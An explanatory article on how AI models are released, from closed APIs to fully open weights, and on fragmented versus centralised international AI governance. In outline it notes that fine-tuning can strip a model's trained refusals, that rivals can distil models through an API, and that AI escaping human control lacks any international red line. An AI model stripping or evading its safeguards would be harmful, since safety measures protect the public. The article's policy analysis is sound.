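# Fragmented or unified global AI governance, and open or closed AI models

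## How AI models are released, from closed to open

AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and institutions through which states and companies steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. States disagree about whether each government should make its own rules or a common body should make them for all. Developers disagree about whether to publish a finished model for anyone to download or keep it on their own machines and sell it as a service. The two disagreements affect each other, because a published model can spread to countries where its home country's laws don't apply, and because competing governments care whose models the rest of the world uses. Much of the argument depends on what "open" means, and people apply the word to very different kinds of release.

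### What a developer has to release

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a very long list of numbers. Before training, the numbers are random and the model produces gibberish. The developer then runs text through the model, has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the numbers slightly after every batch to improve the predictions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes six models, the largest of which was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in the main stage and about 1.9 trillion more in a later stage on selected material. The resulting numbers are called the model's weights, or parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

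Training a model requires computing power, or "compute", from specialised chips, most often graphics processors (GPUs), working together for weeks. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. Most people never handle the weights and instead use a model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. With API access, the provider runs the model on its own machines and can monitor, limit or cut off each user.

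Safeguards keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse. Others are outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, or the power to close an account. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, can give a model new skills and can also undo its training to refuse.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that some abilities carry over. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also released six distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the full model. According to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), most people who ran "DeepSeek" on their own computers at the time were running one of these small versions. Distillation needs only outputs, so a rival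 can attempt it through an API without access to the original weights.

A binding law is a rule that a state can enforce with penalties. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or government can drop without legal consequence. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* mentions one example, Google's part in the US government's pre-release testing of models. An export control is a law requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad.

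### Seven degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted online access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. For governance, it helps to combine hosted access with cloud or API access and add separate levels for fine-tuning and licence terms, which makes seven.

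At the closed end, a developer uses a model only inside the company, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Such a model can still be important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of research aims, notes that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. One of its priorities is developing a way for outside authorities to learn of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds.

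A developer can offer limited access to a model by admitting only selected users, whom it vets. A public API is open to anyone with an account. Some providers also let API customers fine-tune models. The customer uploads examples, and the provider does the training and keeps the resulting weights. This was still unusual in 2023, when *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a study of copyright and generative AI, described OpenAI's new fine-tuning service as a notable exception.

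In all these arrangements, the weights stay on machines that the developer or a licensed host controls. Researchers call this structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that its purpose is to let the developer enforce usage policies, monitor use, and revoke access. The paper proposes that regulators rather than companies should run the access tiers.

In the remaining degrees of openness, the developer publishes the weights online. Under a restrictive licence, anyone can download them, but the terms forbid certain uses or require certain users to sign a contract. A free licence such as Apache 2.0 permits almost any use, including modification and resale, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. A full release also includes the training data and code, so outsiders can study how the model was made and, with enough compute, rebuild it.

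| Degree of access | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Selected users | The developer; chosen users see outputs | The developer | The developer, with logs from user organisations where the terms demand them | The developer |
| Public API | The developer; the public sees outputs | The developer | The developer or its licensed host | The developer, for one user or for all |
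| API with fine-tuning | The developer; customers see outputs | The developer; customers within the limits of the service | The developer, including the examples that customers upload | The developer, including customers' own versions |
| Downloadable weights, restrictive licence | Anyone, but only the weights and what the developer adds | Anyone in practice; the licence limits who may do so lawfully | Each host sees its own users; nobody sees all of them | Nobody; the developer can sue but cannot delete copies |
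| Downloadable weights, free licence | Anyone, but only the weights and what the developer adds | Anyone, lawfully | Each host sees its own users; nobody sees all of them | Nobody |
| Full release with data and code | Anyone, including how the model was made | Anyone, including by retraining from an early stage | Each host sees its own users; nobody sees all of them | Nobody |

Developers of downloadable models usually offer an API too, and they can watch and cut off the customers who use it. The lower rows of the table describe people who use the model without the API. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggests an option that would add a row in the middle, in which some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, much as researchers get restricted access to medical databases. The weakness of this proposal is that every recipient would have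 to keep the file secure for as long as it was dangerous.

Not everyone accepts that openness forms a ladder. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting known as the Columbia Convening, sorted existing definitions into gradients, scores and yes-or-no tests. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma reject the single scale. They break an AI system into data, model artifacts, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure, and note that a developer can open any of these while closing the others. They propose that policymakers use a matrix instead. A matrix seems right for questions about transparency, because a model with secret data and excellent documentation is neither more nor less open than one with public data and poor documentation. The ladder works well enough for questions about control, because access to the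 weights determines whether anyone but the developer can run the model.

### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can close an API within a day, but it can't recall weights it has published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as having "no undo button". Weights are files that work without any connection to the developer, so people who download them can copy them, share them and run them without the developer's knowledge. If the developer deletes the original from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, the copies remain. If it finds a flaw and releases a corrected version, people can keep using the flawed one.

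The permanence of an open release is more serious than that of a published book because the model's safeguards can be lost. Anyone who runs the weights privately starts without the filters and account checks that surround a hosted model. The model's trained refusals remain, but fine-tuning can remove them with what Özcan and colleagues describe as minimal cost and effort. They also cite evidence that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks spread across borders and no government can recall a released model. Its proposed remedies include deliberately retraining a model for harm before release, to measure the worst case, and tools for tracing harmful models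 once they circulate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for policymakers, describes one possible way to judge whether a release is harmful. This approach considers marginal risk, meaning how much the release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. By that reasoning, the first open-weight model at a new level of ability adds much more risk than the tenth. A developer using this approach can make a sensible decision at the time of release and still turn out to be wrong, because nobody yet knows what people will learn to do with the model over the following years.

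The permanence of released weights can also be useful. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which tests whether AI can imitate Korean survey respondents, compares Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash with K-EXAONE, an open-weight model from the Korean company LG. It notes that a researcher can keep one fixed copy of open weights and rerun it indefinitely, while a commercial provider's hosted version can change over time. A hospital or ministry that builds on an API has more reason to worry, since the provider can end the service.

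Developers cannot always fully withdraw a closed model either. Someone who has distilled it, by training another model on its outputs, keeps the result, and the developer cannot recover weights that a thief has copied. But a company can try to prevent theft and detect customers who distil its model, with varying success, whereas these protections are pointless once it has published the weights.

### Open weights and open source

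The term "open source" comes from software, where it has a settled meaning. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into a program that people can only run. Nobel and colleagues trace the practice of sharing source code to academic and government researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. Companies later kept their code secret, and in response the modern movement to share it formed in the 1980s around Richard Stallman's GNU Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anyone with a program's source code and a free licence can see how the program works, change it and rebuild it.

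The nearest thing to source code in AI is the training data together with the code that turned the data into a model, rather than the weights, which are billions of numbers with no explanation. Describing a model as "open-weight" means claiming only that people can download those numbers, while describing it as "open source" means claiming that they can study how the model was made, reproduce it, and use it freely. Özcan and colleagues complain that many releases described as open source leave out the data or the full code, and that the label therefore overstates what the public gets. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) had already distinguished fully open models from those that are merely downloadable, on the grounds that benefits and risks both depend on exactly which components a developer makes public.

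Two releases from 2026 show how much developers' openness can differ. The Institute of Foundation Models released *K2-Horizon* with 380 checkpoints (snapshots of the models at successive points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The models and data carry the Apache 2.0 licence, except for one web dataset under a Creative Commons licence. For some of the data used in the later stages of training, the institute provided software to regenerate the data instead of the data itself. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published its much larger Kimi K3 in July. According to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026), the release consisted of the weights, a technical report and three pieces of software from the training system, without the training data. A researcher who finds a strange behaviour in a K2-Horizon model can look for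 the point in training where it appeared and search the data for a cause, but can only examine the finished model in the case of K3. Moonshot AI accurately describes K3 as "open-weight" on the model's download page.

### Hard cases

The K3 licence makes even that modest label somewhat questionable. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, and it excludes no country by name. But a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its corporate group has taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Simon Willison (2026) notes that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had only the display requirement. The blog Interconnected calls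 the new twelve-month revenue threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

The change happened for financial reasons. BestHub, a trade site, describes how Chinese cloud companies sold cheap subscriptions to free models, undercutting the developers who had paid to train them.

Some users think the condition disqualifies K3 as an open model. In *Bemol*, a discussion thread on the K3 download page, one person insists that K3 is "Open Weight, not Open Source!" and another answers that "it's not even open weights". The first is right. The missing data and the restriction on hosts each prevent K3 from being open source. The second has a fair complaint about the legal terms but is wrong to conclude that the weights aren't open. A university or a foreign ministry can download K3 and run it without asking Moonshot, which no closed model allows. K3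 therefore belongs in the category of downloadable weights under a restrictive licence.

The effect of such a restriction depends on whom it targets. A large cloud company has contracts and a reputation to protect, so it will usually comply. Google Cloud, for example, tells customers to review the K3 terms before they deploy the model. Others have less to lose. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. Similarly, a clause that barred a whole country would bind firms there that want to do business abroad, but it would not stop the country's army from using the model.

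Gemini 4 Carbon is at the closed end of the scale. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google announced it on 28 October 2026 as a model for software engineering and cybersecurity, and at first gave it only to a subset of cyber defenders. Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 partners, including governments, national cyber agencies and operators of power and telephone networks, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Under the conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants. Partner organisations may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how those employees use the model, and may not share or resell access.

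In October, a national cyber agency in the programme could have access to Carbon, but a small software firm could not. Carbon was a closed model for both, because Google kept the weights. Google delayed the wider release to refine the safeguards. Carbon's score of 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can tell which software flaws an attacker could exploit, suggests why those safeguards mattered. Pogorelec notes that Google ran the test without guardrails. Anyone who held the weights would have roughly that unguarded model. On 10 November, thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened Carbon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

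Moonshot AI had also widened access to K3 in July. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced the model on 16 July through the company's website and API, and the company released the weights on 27 July. Both developers made the change in under a fortnight, but Google can still narrow access to its model again.

The last difficulty with K3 is its size, 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, about 104 billion parameters. This reduces computation but not storage, because any part may be needed for the next token. The files take up 1.56 terabytes. 凤凰网 calculated that 25 Mac mini computers from the 2024 range, each with the largest memory option, could just about hold them, but with no memory left to run the model and no connection fast enough to make the machines useful together. Moonshot recommends 64 or more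 accelerator chips. The commentator 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, put the cost of that at over 17 million yuan, well above two million US dollars, and the power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts.

The true minimum is lower. The American cloud company Lambda ran one copy on 16 GPUs and got a total of about 298 tokens a second across 32 simultaneous requests. This setup handled only text and limited each request to about 49,000 tokens, while the full model accepts a million. It still requires data-centre hardware, and most users will do better to pay for the API, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a cheaper substitute for its rivals' models.

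So anyone can download a model for free that few can afford to run. This does not make K3 closed, because cloud providers, large firms and governments in many countries can now each decide whether to run it, instead of one company deciding who may. 张 counted six platforms outside China that supported it on the day the weights came out. Cost is also a weaker barrier than secrecy because it falls over time. The weights remain available while chips get cheaper and engineers compress models and distil smaller ones from them.

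### Who publishes and who withholds in late 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, while most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The open-weight models in *JFinBench* (2026), a test built on Japanese financial exams, include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, as well as Mistral Large 4 from France. Nvidia in the United States, LG in South Korea and an institute in Abu Dhabi also publish weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Few companies keep to one policy. According to the same report, OpenAI released open weights in 2025 for the first time since 2019. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, according to Interconnected, while Alibaba has experimented with keeping its most advanced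 Qwen model on its own cloud. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely, and by 张's count it had 133 signatories within days. OpenAI and Google signed it, although they keep their own strongest models closed, and Anthropic did not.

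## What fragmented and unified governance mean, and the case for each

The companies that publish or withhold these models answer to different governments, and no international body has authority over all of them. Writers on AI policy usually call this fragmentation, and some want a single global authority to replace it. The term can mean at least four conditions, each of which can exist without the others.

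### Four meanings of fragmentation

In the simplest sense, governance is fragmented when many institutions work on the same subject. By 2020 the United Nations agencies for labour, telecommunications, aviation and shipping had all begun some work on AI, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp reported in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Almost every state belongs to these agencies, so dividing the work among them excludes few states. Their rules also need not conflict, since one agency may regulate crewless ships while another regulates drones.

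People also call governance fragmented when the rules differ from place to place, which can happen even among states that sign the same declaration. China, the United States and the European Union all signed the one from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, but their domestic approaches differed. According to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024), the EU was legislating to protect individual rights, China was controlling what chatbots could say about the state, and the United States relied mainly on voluntary commitments. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of policy language in the three jurisdictions, finds that they all use the vocabulary of "AI safety" but apply it to different things, so agreeing on the term may settle very little.

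Exclusive membership is a separate matter. The OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, then based a declaration on them (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025, *Network architecture for global AI policy*). Governments outside the OECD thus endorsed much the same principles without having had a vote on the original wording.

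Technology can be incompatible too. Code tailored to Nvidia's chips must be changed to run on Google's AI chips, although both companies are American and obey the same laws. Conversely, the American cloud company Lambda could run China's Kimi K3 on its own machines, although the two countries' AI rules differ widely.

Cihon and colleagues define fragmentation as a patchwork of institutions that deal with one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. This definition covers everything above except technology, and most of the scholarly debate follows it. Under this definition, a proposal to "end fragmentation" could mean merging organisations, aligning laws or letting more countries in, and achieving one of these would not achieve the others.

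### Degrees of unity

Unified governance also takes several forms. Suppose a Japanese company has tested whether its model can help with cyberattacks and wants to sell the model in Europe.

Under centralisation, one institution oversees the subject for both Japan and the EU, sets the test, and might also run it. Under harmonisation, Japan and the EU keep their own regulators but enact the same test. Under mutual recognition, the two tests can differ, and European regulators accept a pass on the Japanese test. Under coordination alone, the regulators exchange findings and warn each other of problems, but the company still has to satisfy both.

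Real arrangements mix these approaches. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, points out that the EU's AI Act both harmonises and centralises, because it applies the same rules in every member state and gives a central AI Office some of the supervision. Schiff also describes aviation safety, under a UN agency, as one of the most closely harmonised fields of regulation in the world. Kerry and colleagues want mutual recognition among AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Centralisation does not require identical rules. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a single framework in which each country writes its own pledge.

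Harmonisation takes away some of a government's freedom to write its own law. Under mutual recognition, a government keeps its own law but has to trust foreign laboratories, which is probably harder for rivals. The United States and China, for example, could in principle adopt the same test for dangerous capabilities long before either would accept the other's results.

### Regime complexes, and why states build rival institutions

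The standard theory of overlapping institutions comes from Raustiala and Victor's 2004 paper on who owns plant genes, *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. In international relations, a regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow on some subject. The paper showed that five regimes governed the ownership of plant genes. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement set minimum standards for patents and similar rights, and the Convention on Biological Diversity promoted sharing the profits from genetic resources. A convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's food agency and a network of crop research centres each governed another part. There was no agreed hierarchy to determine which rule would prevail if two conflicted.

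Raustiala and Victor named this a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They expected existing agreements to limit what negotiators can put in new ones, governments to take an issue to whichever forum suits them (forum shopping), and rules from separate negotiations to be inconsistent. They also expected diplomats to choose broad wording and work out the details later, during implementation, because nobody can reopen every treaty at once. This may explain some of the vagueness of AI declarations, since a text that has to sit beside dozens of others is easier to agree on if it commits nobody to specifics.

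States also create overlap deliberately. In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) describe how a coalition that cannot change an institution from within may move the issue to another existing body, which they call regime shifting, or found a new one with different rules, which they call competitive regime creation. Donor governments and foundations did the latter in global health when they set up separate funds for vaccines and for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, ending the World Health Organization's monopoly.

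Whether this happens depends on bargaining. The coalition needs an alternative that would serve its interests, and powerful states find one more easily. If the coalition's threat to turn to that alternative is believable, the institution will normally adapt to keep its members. The contest begins when the institution doubts the threat, or when a member with a veto blocks the change. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* adds a more hopeful stage. A rival body reduces the gains from cooperation at first, but creating one takes enough resources to show that the dissatisfied states are serious. The two sides may then reach an accommodation, so a new institution is weak evidence of a permanent split.

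### Six considerations from the history of treaties

Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked whether AI should have a central body instead of a regime complex. They did not specify a design for that body, and used the record of trade, environmental and arms agreements to estimate the general benefits and drawbacks of centralisation. Of their six considerations, political power and efficiency favour centralisation, while slowness and the difficulty of winning members weigh against it. Whether the other two, forum shopping and coordination, favour it depends on the design.

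**Political power.** Cihon and colleagues use the WTO as their model of a strong central body. Its rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. No equivalent body has authority over environmental agreements. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-depleting chemicals, although they are potent greenhouse gases. States took decades to correct this through the Kigali Amendment. The contrast favours a central body, but the WTO's strength also deterred measures that might have helped the environment, so how desirable a powerful institution is depends on its rules. Cihon and colleagues also concede that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American backing and may simply have reflected American power.

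**Efficiency and participation.** Hundreds of environmental agreements, many overlapping, have produced what lawyers call treaty congestion. Each has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer states struggle to staff them all. AI forums are especially expensive to staff because each needs machine-learning experts, who are scarce. This also favours centralisation, and later figures seem to lend the argument some support. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. The cost of attending cannot explain the whole gap, because some of these initiatives were invitation-only and the absent states had not been invited. A central body would help those states only if it admitted them.

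**Slowness and brittleness.** In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison is slightly unfair to the larger group, since the Uruguay Round also produced the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. But AI developers release new models every few weeks, so even eight months would be slow. Cihon and colleagues add that negotiations tend to take longer when, as with AI, a few states have much larger stakes in a technology and private companies know more about it than governments do.

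A central institution can also be hard to reform once it is established. In the 1990s, the International Labour Organization had great difficulty changing how it made rules. Centralisation may also help lobbyists, who need to influence only one body, and critics accused the World Health Organization of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. This history counts against centralisation, but less so because fragmentation can favour rich lobbyists too. A company rich enough to lobby one agency can also send people to twenty forums, which a charity cannot. Expiry dates and scheduled renegotiation can keep an institution from becoming rigid, and Cihon and colleagues conclude that such details affect brittleness far more than centralisation does.

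An international agreement rarely has both many members and strict terms. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. Smaller arrangements sometimes reach states that the main treaty cannot. By some accounts, a US-led partnership in the Asia-Pacific obtained voluntary climate commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Cihon and colleagues count this trade-off against a central body, which would have to either exclude important states or weaken its rules to include them. But the trade-off can change with time. Chesterman notes that the human rights agreements of the twentieth century deliberately began with wide participation and limited duties, and that broad norms grew from them.

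In the 1980s, rich countries turned to **forum shopping** to get stronger patent protection. They could not get it at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country had one vote and developing countries wanted weaker standards, so they took the subject into the Uruguay Round of trade talks. Morse and Keohane describe how developing countries expected a narrow deal on counterfeit goods but eventually had to choose between accepting a full agreement on intellectual property and losing the benefits of the new trade system. Campaigners against landmines also switched forums. When the UN's conventional-weapons talks stalled, they and sympathetic governments left and produced the Ottawa Treaty banning landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it.

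Forum shopping mostly serves the powerful, but a rival forum can occasionally protect people from them by correcting the original one. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council froze the assets of people it associated with al-Qaida, without giving them a hearing. Dissatisfied governments made little headway until 2008, when the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that applied the sanctions to one of them, a Saudi named Yassin Kadi. Faced with losing Europe's cooperation, the Council created an ombudsperson to hear appeals and later strengthened the office. Morse and Keohane counted 26 people removed from the sanctions list through these appeals and three refusals. A unified system with the Security Council at the top would have had no outside court to strike down the regulation.

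A single body can keep its own policies consistent. Separate bodies can also coordinate by adjusting to one another, and they sometimes merge. The post-war tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral trade treaties eventually came together in the WTO, but that took decades, with much forum shopping and inaction along the way. Defenders of "polycentric" governance, in which many centres make rules, reply that variety is valuable because governments can try different policies and copy what works. Cihon and colleagues leave the question open for AI, but they note that some measures, such as control over computing power, would affect nearly every use of the technology at once, which makes it hard for separate bodies to act independently.

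### What has happened since 2020

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be an improvement, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Because fragmentation would probably persist for now, they said researchers should monitor whether the many bodies were organising themselves or falling short. They proposed looking for conflict and coordination between the bodies, and for signs that anyone was filling the gaps.

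The prediction that fragmentation would persist was right. Geith, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, tracked international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 and found that no central regulatory institution had emerged. A later count by Geith and two co-authors found more than a hundred institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, summarise its results: the institutions form no hierarchy, cluster in Europe, and differ only weakly in what they do, which suggests that they don't divide the work efficiently.

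Like-minded states have coordinated on AI governance. Kerry and colleagues describe how voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies became the basis of a G7 code of conduct in 2023, and how the OECD then developed a system for companies to report on their compliance. The Global Partnership on AI, a separate body with many of the same members, partnered with the OECD in 2024. Cihon and colleagues hoped to find this kind of self-organisation.

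The evidence of conflict comes mainly from outside that group. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen AI instruments and institutions on their stated purposes, adding points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting them for emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the UN's new AI bodies scored zero, and WAICO, which China had proposed but not yet founded, scored +2. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as competitive regime creation. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The scores are one team's judgement, and rules with different emphases do not necessarily conflict. A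 government could in principle pursue development through one organisation and safety through another.

The complex has done poorly at filling gaps. Most of what the international bodies have produced is non-binding. UN experts have met about autonomous weapons every year since 2017 but made halting progress, and Chesterman observes that governments become less willing to accept even voluntary limits as they become more able to deploy such weapons. No international red line covers AI that escapes human control, which Chesterman considers the most serious omission. Coordination has thus developed among allies and on matters of principle, but has fallen short on the hardest security questions.

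The conclusion about design is harder to test, because governments have not built a general-purpose regulator. Chesterman writes that at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 they had "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious structure. Kerry and colleagues report that member states declined to set up an AI development fund under the UN Secretariat and sidestepped a proposed body to coordinate technical standards. WAICO might yet provide a test. A month before its founding, Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five for organisational machinery. This was the lowest score in their set, shared with two declarations that were never meant to be organisations. They also wrote that it was still undefined who would pay and who would decide.

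One idea from the 2020 paper now has enough history to learn from. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the scientific panel that advises governments on climate change. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019. The plan moved to the OECD and became the Global Partnership on AI, which opened in 2020 with 15 members. The UN later created its own scientific panel, open in principle to the whole world, which first met in July 2026. Forum shopping produced a small body within two years of the proposal, while a universal one took eight, roughly as the history of trade negotiations would suggest.

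### Managing fragmentation or planning it

Several writers have since stopped treating fragmentation as a problem to solve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* makes the argument most bluntly, saying that governments are building incompatible rules and that the companies that learn to work with them will shape the technology. It is about adopting AI in places such as banks, hospitals and city governments, where companies already cope with local regulation. Its advice is sound for a firm with a compliance department, but less useful to a government worried about a model that someone else has released.

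Kerry and colleagues, in a Brookings Institution commentary, defend fragmentation on its merits. They argue that a "network of networks" adapts faster than a central agency and survives the failure of any one part, and that duplicated efforts serve as natural experiments, some of which will fail. Their model is the internet, whose technical standards come from a loose collection of organisations with little government involvement. They admit that the internet also spread harmful information and needed security added later.

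Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, draw a different lesson from almost the same history. They see cyberspace as a cautionary tale of extreme fragmentation caused by discord among the major powers. Both descriptions are accurate. Network operators everywhere gain from using the same protocols, so they agree on them without a central authority, while governments that attack one another's computers have no such common interest. AI governance contains both kinds of problem, and *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) divides the field along this line. It accepts the theory of regime complexes for commercial AI, with its standards bodies and ethics boards, but rejects it for rival national security programmes, which it describes as opposed architectures with incompatible aims.

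Klein and Patrick accept that a regime complex will govern AI, but they want governments to plan it. They assign it four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits, and collective security. Separate institutions could pursue each function with whichever members it requires, and could begin before anyone ratifies a treaty. Klein and Patrick warn that the system could be incoherent, with nobody accountable for the gaps, and that rival bodies could undermine each other. They recommend negotiating shared principles at the start and including adversaries where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to Bletchley. The plan is sensible, but it requires a good deal of cooperation between governments, and a regime complex is necessary because that cooperation is lacking.

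Chesterman's essay takes up this difficulty in a review of a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with two others. According to LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, the book warns that many designs will prove too static as the technology, the law and world politics change. Maas sets out choices for governments, such as whether to regulate developers or users, and whether to act early on poor information or late at greater cost. Chesterman admires the book but objects to its constant use of "we", because a list of options is little use without someone who has both the power to choose and a reason to.

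Power over AI is also divided between states and a few companies. In the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to bring their digital laws into line with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. States still have strong tools, such as American export controls on advanced chips, but can drop them quickly. The Biden administration imposed controls on the weights of certain closed models in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce them. A unified institution would depend on these governments and have to deal with these companies.

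### The case for one agency

In 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal for a single body. They called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee efforts to build superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea.

Their strongest reply to the defenders of networks is that having several institutions doesn't always protect against the failure of one. If one of five programmes for training officials collapses, the other four continue. But the effect of a restriction on a dangerous activity depends on the least restrictive country able to carry it out, so five forums that all exclude that country provide no backup for one another. Chesterman makes a version of this point, comparing AI to terrorism and cybersecurity, where bad actors can move or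 hide their location, and adds that companies may also relocate to escape strict rules. Open weights make the problem worse, since a model can spread worldwide if a single country permits its publication. Governments also cannot treat a failed experiment as a useful lesson if its result is permanent.

An agency for this purpose could be narrow. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body might cover only high-risk applications, or only the large-scale computing that AI requires. Few companies and countries can train the most capable models, so the agency would have few parties to inspect. If other institutions oversaw AI in hospitals, schools and banks, the agency would also avoid much of the slowness and congestion of larger organisations.

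Two objections remain. Kerry and colleagues point out that nuclear energy was never a general-purpose technology, whereas the same AI system can design a medicine or a weapon, so inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous work from ordinary business inside the same data centre. The second objection is that states with a technological lead have generally opposed limits on autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare, and a new agency would not change their interests. Chesterman thinks major institutional change usually needs a crisis, as when the atomic agency was created after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though governments agreed to protect the ozone layer without a comparable catastrophe.

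The weak-link argument is sound, but it supports common rules among the states that host frontier developers more directly than any particular organisation. Those states could adopt the same limits by treaty and inspect one another. An agency would add permanent inspectors and a place to settle disputes, which are worth having once the limits exist. Kerry and colleagues say that no wider consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree, and a central agency probably also requires the two countries to agree first.

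## The international forums and where they diverge

The United States and China both take part in several bodies that deal with AI, but none of them can give orders to either country. The table lists the main forums as of early December 2026. Only the Council of Europe's convention creates legal duties about how governments handle AI, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

| Forum | Who belongs | What it can decide | Does it bind? | Position on open models |
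|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts from all UN regions | What the evidence shows | No | Makes no policy recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states; companies and civil society also attend | Nothing; it is a place for discussion | No | Open models are a permitted topic |
| UNESCO | Nearly every state | Recommendations, including one on AI ethics (2021) | No | No rule on publishing weights |
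| OECD and the Global Partnership on AI | 46 countries and the EU in the Partnership | Principles and shared research | No | Favours open-source tools and open datasets; no rule on weights |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | A code of conduct for developers | No | Advises developers to secure their weights |
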